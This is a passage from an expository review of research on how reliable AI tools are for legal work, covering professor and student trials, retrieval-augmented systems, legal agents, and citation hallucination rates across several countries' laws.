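*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders et al., 2026) compared answers from AI tools with answers from contracts professors. Sixteen American professors wrote questions of the kind students ask in office hours, and the researchers chose 40. Each professor answered ten questions written by other professors. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 40 without any materials, and Google's NotebookLM answered them with access to the professors' casebook. The professors then compared anonymous answers in pairs and chose the one in each pair that they would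 rather give a student.

The sixteen professors preferred the AI answer to a colleague's about 75% of the time, and each of them chose AI answers more often than human ones. They flagged 3.5% of AI answers and 12.1% of professors' answers as harmful to learning. The share of answers flagged ranged from 1% to almost 40% across individual professors, so the best professors' answers were at least as safe as the models'.

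To rank everyone on one scale, Salinas and colleagues used a Bradley-Terry model. In its standard form, this gives each participant $i$ a strength $\beta_i$ such that

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i}+e^{\beta_j}}.$$

Gemini came first, the best professor second and NotebookLM third. Access to the casebook didn't help NotebookLM even on questions that the casebook answered. The researchers suggest that Gemini was already strong in first-year contract law and that long documents may have been a distraction. GPT-4's strong results on well-established rules in the 2024 Stanford study fit that explanation.

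The professors were told to spend no more than about three minutes writing each answer and to do no research, so the comparison is with what a professor might say after class. Preferences also don't directly measure accuracy, and a judge could flag a true answer as harmful if it was confusing. But style doesn't seem to explain the whole result. The researchers had told the models to match the length of typical human answers, and the models won more often than length, clarity and similar features predicted.

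The professors judged only the two Google systems, in August 2025. To judge newer models, Salinas and colleagues used another model, Llama 4 Maverick. They first checked that its judgments matched the professors' majority about as well as the most typical professor's did. Llama ranked Claude Opus 4.7 highest and every model above the average professor. It also ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

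### Law students working with AI

Lawyers normally edit what these tools produce, so the quality of the finished work matters more than that of the raw answer. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomized trial of AI help with legal analysis. Law students using GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and inconsistently.

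Newer tools did better in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), the trial of 127 students mentioned earlier. Each student did two tasks without AI, two with o1-preview and two with the search-based tool Vincent AI. The tasks included writing a legal memo, analyzing a complaint and drafting a nondisclosure agreement. LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports the gains from the working paper, and Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* reports the number of hallucinations in each group.

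| | No AI | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in quality (four of six tasks) | Baseline | 8–15% | 10–28% |
| Time saved (five of six tasks) | Baseline | 14–37% | 12–28% |
| Hallucinations found | 4 | 3 | 11 |

Vincent AI and o1-preview both made the students' writing clearer and better organized, and o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis in three tasks. Neither helped with the nondisclosure agreement. Students using o1-preview were more accurate when analyzing a single document supplied with the task, while Vincent AI lowered accuracy on one task, according to Law360.

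The students working without AI also produced four hallucinations. Each group had about 254 assignments, so the rates were roughly 1% to 4% if no assignment contained more than one hallucination. vLex's *Ready for Primetime* advertised that Vincent AI "hallucinates even less than human researchers", but that claim is based on Vincent AI's three hallucinations compared with the students' four. Even the gap between 11 and 4 could be due to chance. If each of those 15 hallucinations had been equally likely to appear in either group, a split at least that uneven would happen about 12% of the time.

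Schwarcz and colleagues state that OpenAI and vLex gave the students free access but didn't fund the work. Funding came from two law firms and the two universities' law schools. Both tools are now old, and Vincent AI ran on GPT-4o at the time, according to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks*.

In a further trial, published in April 2026, four Minnesota professors, including Schwarcz, tested whether using AI early in a project would leave about 100 students with a weaker grasp of the law. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes the design. The students first summarized a legal rule from five supplied sources, with or without Gemini 2.5 Pro. All of them then took a short comprehension test and wrote a second memo applying the rule to a client's problem without AI. They then had 20 minutes to revise that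 memo with Gemini.

Students who used Gemini for the summary did 50% to 70% better on it, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, and they also wrote better second memos without AI. The professors had expected AI use to reduce comprehension, and it didn't. But the students could consult their summaries while writing the second memo, so those who had used Gemini had better notes. That could explain their advantage even if they understood the rule no better than the others.

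The final revision improved many weak memos but made some of the strong ones worse. Part of this may be regression to the mean, since a very high grade was probably partly luck and the memo would tend to score lower if graded again. Every student revised with Gemini, so there was no comparison group that revised without it. The trial also provides little evidence about invented authorities, because the students didn't have to find their own sources.

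### How many errors do courts make?

Courts make mistakes too, so a tool that makes some errors could still improve on an overloaded court. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studies cases in which a company that bought someone's debt sued for it and the debtor didn't respond. The court can then rule for the company by default, but only if the company's papers meet the legal requirements. In Los Angeles, court attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements.

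For the study, trained law students rechecked 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over. They also found that 10% had an inconsistency that should have reduced the amount awarded, and 32% had errors that the company should have had to correct before getting judgment. In a sample of 92 requests for judgment, the court rejected none on these grounds, although six had defects serious enough to prevent judgment.

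Worledge and colleagues then built an assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For each requirement, it finds the relevant pages, extracts quotations and checks that they appear in the file. It then recommends an answer and highlights the quotations for the user. The researchers had 66 law students review 12 cases each, with or without the assistant. The table shows how often each was right.

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
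|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and suit filed in time | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Request consistent with the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Valid sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |

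Averaged over the seven requirements, the students were right about 88% of the time when working alone and 94% with the assistant. With it, they also spent 26% less time on each requirement. The assistant would have scored about 93% on its own, so most of the improvement came from following its advice. The students caught most of its mistakes, but they accepted some errors that students working alone had avoided.

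The trial is less informative about the worst errors because only 11 cases had fatal defects. Students rejected 9 of them (82%) with the assistant and 8 (73%) without it. The evidence is better for inflated requests, where students caught 17 of 18 with the assistant and 11 of 18 without it.

Even without AI, the students rejected bad cases far more often than the court had. They had up to ten minutes per case and an explicit checklist, which the court's standard procedure lacks. Some of the improvement a court might credit to an AI assistant could therefore come from the checklist alone.

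The answer key also limits how precisely anyone can measure the remaining errors. The trained reviewers agreed on the date of last payment in only 88% of cases before the researchers added a third review and took the majority answer. Students with the assistant matched the majority answer just as often, so some of their apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements about what the documents prove.

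## Where do errors enter when a model searches or works in several steps?

A search-based system can make errors before its language model starts writing. *CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026), a test built on Canadian court decisions, includes a question written as if by someone whose ex keeps coming back into their house, even after the police got involved. The person asks whether there is a real penalty and how to make it stop.

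To answer, the system must find decisions about people who enter a home after being told to stay out. It has already cut its collection into passages and now ranks them by how relevant they seem. A keyword search such as the standard method BM25 scores each passage by the words it shares with the question, giving rare words more weight. A meaning-based search turns the question and every passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and picks the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's.

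For this question, two meaning-based searches returned a murder case in which the police had entered the accused's home, an equipment trailer, without permission. The passage involves police and an unwelcome entry, but the roles are reversed. Another search returned a case about someone who had abused a partner for four years, and the passage doesn't discuss entering a home.

A search of legal documents can easily return the wrong one because so many resemble each other. In *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025) used questions about non-disclosure agreements to test a standard search over 362 contracts. More than 95% of the passages it returned came from the wrong contract. The agreements share most of their wording and differ mainly in names and dates, which a passage from the middle may not contain. Adding a short summary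 of the whole contract to each passage reduced these errors considerably.

A search can also miss the document that matters. Cengiz (2026), in *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law*, tested searches of 82,508 articles of Polish law using questions from an entrance exam for trainee lawyers. Keyword search ranked the right article first for 61.7% of the questions, and meaning-based search for 52.3%. The best system, which had a language model reorder the candidates, reached 72.3%, but its task was easier because it relied on summaries that covered only 27% of the articles, including all of the correct ones.

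A model given the right passage can still misread it or fail to use it. Cengiz asked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 300 questions and had it state the legal basis for each answer. The model was given the correct article for all but 36 questions, which had no correct article to supply. It named the right article for 211 of the 300, so on at least 53 questions it had the correct article and cited something else.

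The passage can also conflict with what the model learned in training. *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) notes that models handle such conflicts inconsistently and sometimes follow their memory. If a statute has just changed, a system could therefore retrieve the new text and still state the old rule. Conversely, a wrong passage can override correct memory. In the Polish test, the model named the right article 47.0% of the time with no text, but only 37.7% of the time when Cengiz gave it the wrong articles from the right statute.

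Finally, the model can add a claim that none of the passages support. In the Canadian test, an automatic grader found no support in the documents for 20% to 29% of the claims in the answers. Zhao and colleagues then examined 25 of these claims from each of two systems. In one system, 58% were real hallucinations, such as misapplied legal tests, rules credited to the wrong decision and confusion between "shall not" and "may not", and in the other, 40% were. The rest were mostly reasonable summaries or background that the grader couldn't match to a passage. These shares imply that about 12% and 9% of all claims from the two systems were hallucinations, but samples of 25 make these estimates very rough.

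### How much does the search matter?

Zhao and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and two small open models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5 9B. To separate the effect of the search from that of the model, they ran each model twice, once with the passages its search had found and once with passages from documents that legal annotators had chosen. With the search results, 42% to 49% of the claims in an answer matched the annotators' answer, compared with 58% to 63% with the annotators' chosen documents.

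Better documents helped but left a large gap, much of which probably isn't error. The models wrote long answers, averaging between about 6,000 and 15,000 characters, and true statements that the annotator hadn't thought worth including counted against them. The search scores are also too harsh, because several decisions could often support a good answer. Experts who reviewed a sample of the results judged some of the documents scored as wrong to be relevant.

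Butler and Butler (2026), in *Legal RAG Bench*, found a larger effect. They wrote 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria and combined three meaning-based searches with two models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Changing the model made little difference to the share of correct answers, which averaged 82.3% for Gemini and 80.7% for GPT-5.2. Changing the search made a big one:

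| Search | Found the labeled passage | Answers correct | Answers with unsupported material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanon 2 Embedder | 86% | 94% | 4% |
| OpenAI Text Embedding 3 Large | 52% | 76.5% | 8.5% |
| Gemini Embedding 001 | 53% | 74% | 13% |

The last column suggests that models invent more when the search returns less useful material. The effect was especially strong for GPT-5.2, which added unsupported material to 3% of its answers with the best search and to 13% and 18% with the others. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed between 4% and 8%.

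Butler and Butler founded Isaacus, which makes Kanon 2 and sponsored the benchmark. Kanon 2 did slightly worse than the general-purpose alternatives in the Canadian test, so its lead may not carry over to other collections. The finding that search matters more than the model comes from comparing two strong models. Using a weak model can change the results much more, as the next study shows.

### Two searches and four models

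Das and colleagues, whose claim-level and answer-level rates appeared earlier, published the most detailed breakdown in August 2026. They used 317 questions from their ClaimRAG-LAW benchmark, 149 in English about the GDPR and 168 in French about Luxembourg's civil code. GPT-4 wrote the questions and reference answers, and a legal expert reviewed them. The team tested four models with each of two search methods, BM25 and the meaning-based E5. Each model received ten passages per question.

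The table gives the claim-level and answer-level rates for all eight systems. The "predicted" columns give the answer-level rate the independence formula would produce.

| System | GDPR: claims | GDPR: answers | Predicted | Civil code: claims | Civil code: answers | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% | 29.5% | 39% | 17.9% | 45.8% | 70% |
| BM25 + Mixtral 8x7B | 3.4% | 20.1% | 29% | 16.4% | 41.1% | 68% |
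| BM25 + GPT-4 | 2.9% | 30.9% | 33% | 4.1% | 15.5% | 25% |
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 1.5% | 20.1% | 24% | 1.2% | 8.3% | 9% |
| E5 + Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% | 48.3% | 60% | 11.2% | 32.1% | 49% |
| E5 + Mixtral 8x7B | 4.7% | 21.5% | 25% | 4.7% | 13.7% | 17% |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 3.0% | 20.1% | 19% | 3.3% | 9.5% | 13% |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 5.6% | 36.2% | 42% | 4.9% | 22.0% | 27% |

GPT-5 with BM25 retrieval did best overall. Llama had the worst results, making an unsupported claim in nearly half its answers about the GDPR when it used E5 retrieval and in nearly half its answers about the civil code when it used BM25.

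The formula predicts more flawed answers than there were in 15 of the 16 cases, so errors tend to cluster in the same answers. The gap is largest for Llama and Mixtral with BM25 search on the civil code. Search may cause the clustering, because when it returns nothing useful for a question, most of that answer can be wrong while answers to other questions have no errors. Finding one unsupported claim in an answer is therefore a reason to trust the rest of it less. Even the best system made more than one unsupported claim in 15 of its 30 flawed GDPR answers.

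Those two civil-code results may also be unfair to the open models. According to the paper that introduced the benchmark, BM25 found about 65% of the points in the reference answers in the runs with Llama and Mixtral, but about 90% in the runs with GPT-4 and GPT-5. Das and colleagues don't explain this difference. The search finishes before the model receives any input, so the choice of model shouldn't affect it. Something else probably differed between the runs, and the difference in search results may account for part of the apparent gap between models.

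### Can a different search make a strong model worse?

Replacing the BM25 retriever with E5 raised GPT-5's share of flawed answers from 20.1% to 36.2% on the GDPR and from 8.3% to 22.0% on the civil code. The same change lowered GPT-4's share from 30.9% to 20.1% on the GDPR and from 15.5% to 9.5% on the civil code.

On the GDPR, E5 found only about 65% of the points in the reference answers, compared with 82% to 86% for BM25. With less retrieved material, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both wrote shorter answers. GPT-4 made roughly half as many claims, and about 3% of them were still unsupported, so fewer of its answers contained an error. GPT-5 also cut its answers nearly in half, but its share of unsupported claims almost quadrupled. It seems to have filled more of the gaps from memory, much as GPT-5.2 did in the Australian test.

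The benchmark also reports the share of claims that were correct but came from the model's memory rather than the retrieved passages, which should test this idea. When E5 replaced BM25, that share rose from 4.7% to 7.9% with GPT-4 and reportedly from 1.6% to 8.6% with GPT-5. But every claim should be either supported by the passages, correct from memory or hallucinated, and the three shares for GPT-5 with BM25 add up to only 94%, so at least one of them must be wrong. If the error is in the memory figure, the true starting point could be 7.6%, and the switch to E5 would hardly have changed GPT-5's share.

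Das and colleagues also had an outside legal expert write 142 new questions, 71 on each law, and tested six of the systems on them. The table shows the share of answers with an unsupported claim.

| System | GDPR (71 questions) | Civil code (71 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 + Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3% | 40.8% |
| E5 + Llama 3.1 8B | 25.4% | 33.8% |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 18.3% | 9.9% |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 4.2% | 8.5% |
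| BM25 + GPT-5 | 22.5% | 33.8% |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 18.3% | 25.4% |

Das and colleagues conclude that the main trends carried over, and Llama still made more errors than GPT-4. But on these questions E5 didn't hurt GPT-5 and may have helped it, though a difference of three to six answers could easily be chance. GPT-4 also did better than GPT-5 with both searches and on both laws. The system that had done best on the benchmark gave flawed answers to a third of the civil-code questions, the same share as Llama with E5.

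The wording of the questions could explain why BM25 lost its advantage. GPT-4 wrote the benchmark questions from the text of the laws, so they probably reuse the laws' vocabulary, which helps a keyword search like BM25. An expert writing freely may use other words. The Canadian results are consistent with this explanation. Their questions imitate how people actually ask, and BM25 put only 19% of the right documents in its top ten, compared with 46% for the best alternative. A company choosing a search method should therefore test it on questions its own users have asked.

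All the rates in this study depend on an automatic checker, whose labels Das and colleagues compared with a legal expert's on 838 claims. The checker caught 1 of 7 contradictions of the GDPR and 8 of 24 contradictions of the civil code, and most of the contradictions it reported weren't real. The strict rates, which count only contradictions, are therefore close to useless. The checker was better at spotting claims that the text didn't address, but between a third and a half of those labels were also wrong. Differences of a few points between systems are therefore not meaningful, though large ones probably are.

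### Questions that assume something false

One benchmark question is how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, but many of the systems answered as if it did.

The benchmark has only 13 questions of this kind, eight on the GDPR and five on the civil code. The expert wrote 26 on the GDPR and, judging from the published percentages, 31 on the civil code. The table converts those percentages into counts of answers with at least one unsupported claim.

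| System | False premise, benchmark (13) | False premise, expert-written (57) | Other expert-written questions (85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 27 (47%) | 32 (38%) |
| E5 + Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 25 (44%) | 17 (20%) |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 4 | 9 (16%) | 11 (13%) |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 3 | 5 (9%) | 4 (5%) |
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 0 | 18 (32%) | 22 (26%) |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 2 | 18 (32%) | 13 (15%) |

GPT-5 with BM25 made no errors on the benchmark's 13 false-premise questions, but it gave flawed answers to almost a third of the expert's questions. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because a model with a true error rate of 32% would answer 13 questions without an error less than 1% of the time. The expert's questions must have been harder for it in some way.

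Every system had a higher error rate on the expert's false-premise questions than on the others. The 2024 test of commercial research products had the opposite result, with the three products and GPT-4 together hallucinating in 14% of their answers to false-premise questions and 29% of their other answers.

Differences between the tests could explain this. Some of the premises in the 2024 test were absurd, such as the theft of sunlight, while a public registry of data protection assessments sounds like something the EU might require. The 2024 test also had many difficult questions about conflicting or changing case law, which made the false-premise questions look easy by comparison.

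The two tests were also graded differently. A person graded the 2024 answers and didn't count refusals as hallucinations, and a system that finds no support for a false premise has a good reason to refuse. Das and colleagues used the automatic checker, which looks for any unsupported claim. A system could correctly reject the premise, explain why the law has no such rule, and still be marked as hallucinating because no passage supports the explanation. Nobody has published a count of how often the systems in this study accepted a premise and how often they rejected it but added unsupported claims. That count would settle most of the disagreement, and with 22 questions in one test and 70 in the other, a person could do it in a few days at most.

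### Does it matter who is asking?

Das and colleagues also sorted the benchmark questions by the type of user they imitate: 55 for citizens, 106 for public officials and 156 for legal experts. They conclude that questions from non-experts are particularly hard. On the civil code, Llama with BM25 gave flawed answers to 80% of the citizens' questions and 26% of the experts'.

But citizens' questions had the lowest error rate of the three groups in 12 of the 16 combinations of system and law. GPT-5 with BM25 made no errors on the citizens' 20 questions about the GDPR, but erred on 23% of the experts'. The largest gaps to citizens' disadvantage came from Llama and Mixtral with BM25 on the civil code, the same runs in which the search did unusually badly.

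Citizens' and experts' questions also differ in content. A citizen would typically ask something like the minimum age at which a child can consent to data processing, which has a short answer in the text, while an expert would ask what conditions must hold before a company can transfer data abroad without the usual safeguards. This helps explain why a good system does better on citizens' questions.

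The Canadian test comes closer to isolating the effect of wording, because Zhao and colleagues had a model write variations on each scenario, half in the style of a legal professional and half in the style of an ordinary person. The basic searches always did better with professional wording. Searches that draft an answer and then search again using the draft narrowed the gap, probably because the draft puts the everyday wording into legal terms. The effect on the final answers was small. Professional wording raised the share of matching claims by about two or three points for Gemini and Gemma and lowered it by about two for Qwen.

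Neither test involved actual citizens, so the results don't show how the systems would cope when people leave out facts, describe the wrong problem or ask follow-up questions, as real users do.

### Agents and their errors

The systems described so far follow a fixed search procedure and then write an answer. An agent chooses its own next step, and each extra step can correct an earlier mistake or build on it.

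*LexAgentHallu*, published in September 2026, tests this on 3,414 items of Chinese law, including exam questions, case analyses and requests for advice. Its list of 27 error types has 19 that concern the law, including the four citation errors described earlier, and eight that concern the way the agent works. The examples given for the second group include:

- An agent settles on a criminal charge before it has read all the facts, then cites only the statutes that fit.
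- It quotes the rule that a loan contract takes effect when the lender provides the money, but drops the condition that the contract must be between natural persons.
- It gets five relevant statutes back from a search and reads only one.
- It reads the date of a case as 2008 when the search result says 2018.
- It forgets an amount of money or a party's name from earlier in the conversation.

The benchmark covers 18 agents. Fifteen combine five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with three ways of organizing the work. ReAct alternates between reasoning and using a tool. Plan-and-Execute writes a plan first. LawThinker, designed for law, searches and then checks what it found. All fifteen had tools for looking up statutes and cases and for searching the web. The other three are small models trained specifically for legal search.

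A language model checked the full record of each agent's reasoning and searches, along with its final answer, for every type of error. It found at least one error in 89% of runs for the best agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro with ReAct, and in 99% for the worst, a small Qwen model with LawThinker.

These figures are a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary questions. The total includes 1,872 closed-ended items, which have a fixed answer. To select them, the researchers had six older or smaller models attempt each candidate question four times, and kept only those on which all 24 attempts failed. If a model would get 95% of everyday questions right, this procedure would discard nearly all of those and keep the rest. It also tends to keep questions with a wrong answer key, since every model will fail those, although legal experts checked the answers afterward.

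The open-ended items didn't go through the filter and had even more errors, so the filter can't be the whole explanation. Nearly every run on case analysis contained an error about the law, compared with 82% of runs on legal knowledge questions. Longer answers give an agent more chances to make a mistake and the grader more chances to report one. The grader agreed with human experts on 87% of its decisions. If it wrongly reported an error in one of every 20 checks, and its mistakes were independent, it would report at least one of the 27 error types in 75% of flawless runs.

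So the number of error types per run is more informative than whether a run had any. On average, the agents committed between 26% and 36% of the legal error types that could apply to an item, which is hard to explain by occasional false alarms.

In the benchmark, the way an agent's work is organized affects some kinds of error more than others. GPT-5.4 made at least one legal error in about 90% of runs whichever method it used, but it made process errors in 46% of runs with LawThinker, 60% with ReAct and 67% with Plan-and-Execute. LawThinker adds extra checking, yet the three Qwen models made more process errors with it than with ReAct, perhaps because weaker models lose track of the additional steps. The benchmark doesn't test the same models without tools, so it can't show whether agents make more or fewer errors than simpler systems.

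### Right answers for the wrong reasons

On closed-ended questions, where an agent's answer can be compared with its reasoning, an average of 68% of the runs that reached the correct answer still contained an error about the law, and 37% contained a process error. The share with a legal error varied much less across the 18 agents, from 61% to 78%, than the share with a process error, which ranged from 7% to 85%. The small models trained for legal search had some of the lowest rates of process error, at 10% or less, partly because they have only one tool to misuse.

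The filter inflates these numbers too. When a question is hard enough that six models fail it, more of the correct answers will be lucky guesses, which come with bad reasoning. The share of correct answers with bad reasoning would presumably be lower on easy questions.

The Polish exam shows a similar gap without that kind of filter. Working from memory, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose the right option out of three for 92.7% of the questions, but named the article that made it right for only 47.0%. When given the correct article, it chose the right option only slightly more often, for 94.3% of the questions. Cengiz suggests that the model can often eliminate the wrong options without consulting a source. A benchmark that scores only the final choice would therefore rate this model as excellent even though it is unreliable for a lawyer who needs the article.

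Wrong reasons behind a right answer matter less to someone who only wants to know whether they can appeal, but they matter a great deal if the facts change slightly, because the same reasoning may then give a wrong answer.

The agents' errors also came in groups. *LexAgentHallu* measures this with lift, which compares how often two types of error occur in the same run with how often they would if they were independent:

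$$\text{Lift}(s,t)=\frac{P(s,t)}{P(s)\,P(t)}.$$

Here $P(s)$ and $P(t)$ are the shares of runs with each error, and $P(s,t)$ is the share with both. A lift of 1 means the errors are unrelated. Wrong deadlines and wrong routes of appeal had a lift of 2.82, which makes sense because the available remedy often depends on how much time has passed. The highest lift, 7.07, was between mistaking the rank of a legal source and mixing up competing legal doctrines. A lift that high is possible only if each error appears in at most 14% of runs, so the combination is fairly rare. The link between deadlines and appeals is more useful in practice, because someone who catches an agent giving a wrong deadline should also check its advice on how to appeal.

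## Does reliability depend on the country and the date of the law?

The tests of search systems and agents used the law of Canada, Poland, Australia, Luxembourg, the EU and China, but their scores don't show which jurisdiction's law models handle best, because the questions, models and grading all differ. Using the same task everywhere, such as summarizing each statute in force, wouldn't make the comparison fair either. One country may put all its family law in a single code while another spreads it over a dozen acts, and legislatures don't all regulate the same things.

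### The same problems in three cities

In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) borrowed an approach from comparative law, where scholars often start from a practical problem and compare how different legal systems deal with it. They took 100 posts from Reddit's legal advice forum, with 25 each on housing, employment and family, and 25 on crime and traffic. They rewrote each post as a short scenario with no hint of its location. In one, a tenant is still waiting for a security deposit 45 days after the lease ended. They then set every scenario in Los Angeles, London and Sydney.

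In late 2024, the researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on the scenarios, apparently without search. Each model had to answer the question, cite the exact provision behind its answer and summarize that provision. The researchers asked every question ten times and kept the reply that came up most often, word for word, which left 900 answers.

Two lawyers compared the summaries with the cited provisions. They called an error minor if the summary was right in most essential respects, for example when the citation was off by one subsection. They called anything worse major. One model cited a section about challenging the loss of parole as the source for a Sydney court's power to issue an arrest warrant for someone who fails to appear.

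The table gives the share of answers with any error, with major errors in brackets.

| Model | Los Angeles | London | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% (13%) | 58% (40%) | 55% (38%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% (25%) | 57% (36%) | 65% (46%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48% (34%) | 49% (36%) | 63% (54%) |
| All three | 45% (24%) | 55% (37%) | 61% (46%) |
| All three, leaving out "no law" answers | 50% (26%) | 61% (42%) | 68% (51%) |

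The last row is calculated from the study's counts. In 86 of the 900 answers, the model said that no written law applied, and the study counts these answers as free of error. Gemini gave 75 of them. Leaving out all 86 doesn't change the order of the cities, but it changes the order of the models. Gemini's overall error rate rises from 53% to 71%, while GPT-4o's is 54% and Claude's is 56%.

The lawyers graded each answer's summary of the law, not its answer to the user's question, so these rates don't measure how often the models gave bad advice. A slightly wrong subsection was enough to count as a minor error, and only 0.5% of the answers cited a law that didn't exist. The grading also required judgment calls. On 201 answers that both lawyers graded, their agreement (Cohen's kappa of 0.66) was lower than in the Stanford study of commercial products.

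To see whether chance could explain the gap between cities, Curran and colleagues used a chi-square test. It compares each observed count $O$ with the count $E$ that we would expect if the city made no difference:

$$\chi^2=\sum\frac{(O-E)^2}{E}.$$

If the city made no difference, we would expect 161 of the 483 answers with errors in each one. The actual numbers were 136, 164 and 183. Including the answers without errors, $\chi^2$ is 15.0, a value that would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries. For major errors, $\chi^2$ was 32.1.

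The test assumes that the 900 answers are independent, but three models given the same scenario probably tend to go wrong together. If they always did, the study would contain only a third as much information. The test value for errors of all kinds would fall to 5.0, and a value at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The value for major errors would fall to 10.7, which would still be very unlikely to arise by chance. The evidence is therefore firmer for major errors than for errors of all kinds.

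The researchers asked each question ten times, and the more often a model repeated its reply word for word, the less likely the reply was to contain an error. The rank correlation was −0.89, where −1 means that the error rate falls with every extra repeat. This overstates how well repetition predicts errors in a single answer, because the researchers seem to have correlated ten group averages, not 900 individual answers. The correlation was weaker for GPT-4o, at −0.60, and ChatGPT 4's consistency was a poor guide to its accuracy in the 2023 test on federal cases.

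### Statutes and precedents in Japan

*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026) compared two kinds of legal authority within one country. Three models from 2024 and 2025 (o3, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus) answered 21 essay questions from the 2021 to 2023 exams. Each model answered every question three times: with no help, with sample questions and answers, and with the samples plus the text of the relevant statutes, for a total of 189 essays.

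A law school graduate checked every law and precedent mentioned in the essays. A mention counted as false if its name or number didn't match a real authority, or if the essay misquoted the source. Of 441 mentions of precedents, 295 (66.9%) were false, compared with 381 of 2,575 mentions of laws (14.8%). The counts of false mentions may leave out real precedents that the essays cited for the wrong point.

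The 66.9% probably reflects o3 more than the other two models. o3 made 539 of the 676 false mentions, partly because it mentioned far more authorities, about 29 per essay compared with 13 for Claude and 6 or 7 for GPT-4o. Choi and colleagues don't report precedents separately for each model, so o3 could account for nearly all the false ones.

The next table gives the share of all mentions, of laws and precedents together, that were false.

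| Model | Question only | With sample answers | With samples and statutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34.7% | 30.8% | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o | 11.7% | 11.5% | 10.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 14.6% | 17.6% | 5.1% |

Comparing the last two columns isolates the effect of supplying the statutes. Claude's false mentions fell from 53 to 18 and o3's from 177 to 126. GPT-4o's rose from 16 to 17, and its rate of false mentions fell only because it also mentioned more authorities correctly. The researchers supplied statutes but no precedents, which may be why so many of o3's false mentions remained.

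Law faculty also graded the essays, giving o3 about 30 points out of 100 and GPT-4o about 17. The model that cites more false law can therefore score higher on an exam.

### Thailand, Ukraine and Saudi Arabia

The strongest current models rarely invent statutes, even when answering questions about the law of Thailand, which has much less legal text online than the United States. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on 500 questions drawn from the decisions of three Thai courts, with results up to November 13, 2026. In one part of the test, the models answered from memory, and the researchers looked up every section of law the models cited.

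Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections and invented none. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of the 4,940 it cited, and Gemini 4 Argon one of 3,692. GLM 5.3 Flash, an open model, invented 14.9% of the sections it cited, and Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, a small open model, invented 53.0%. Across all 33 models, about four-fifths of the invented sections belonged to laws that don't exist.

A cited section can be real but irrelevant, so the researchers also compared the models' citations with the court's. When answering from memory, the large providers' models had F1 scores between 0.26 and 0.60, where 1 means a perfect match. Some of the mismatches were harmless, because the models often added related sections that the court hadn't mentioned. On the Thai bar's grading scale, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.40 out of 10 from memory and 7.78 when it could search the statutes. The best models' remaining errors on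 Thai law are therefore mostly in choosing and applying real provisions.

How often a model seems to invent law also depends on how complete the checker's records are. In *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, Ovcharov (2026) collected 400 answers about Ukrainian law from Claude Haiku 4.5 and three other commercial models, and checked whether each cited article appeared in a database of articles cited by Ukrainian courts. With an early version of the database, 15% to 21% of the citations looked invented. With a much larger version built ten weeks later, the share for the same answers was 0.1% to 1.1%.

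All 54 articles that the early database had flagged turned out to be real. Models could therefore appear to hallucinate more about a country with poor digital records only because the checker can't find its laws. Akarajaradwong and colleagues reduced this risk by leaving out citations that they couldn't confirm or rule out from their records.

*Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (Alrajeh, July 2026) found a much larger gap in accuracy between two laws on the same subject, the GDPR and Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law. It tested three free models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron 3 Super). When asked from memory which article governs a given matter, the models were right 94% to 100% of the time for the GDPR but only 7% to 40% for the Saudi law.

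Other questions had no correct article, and the right response was to say that. One type asked which article of the Saudi law sets a deadline that appears only in the regulations issued under it. The models named an article in six of nine answers. They also described the content of a repealed article in two of four answers. These samples are tiny because usage limits cut the study from 720 planned answers to 372, only 55 of them from Gemini.

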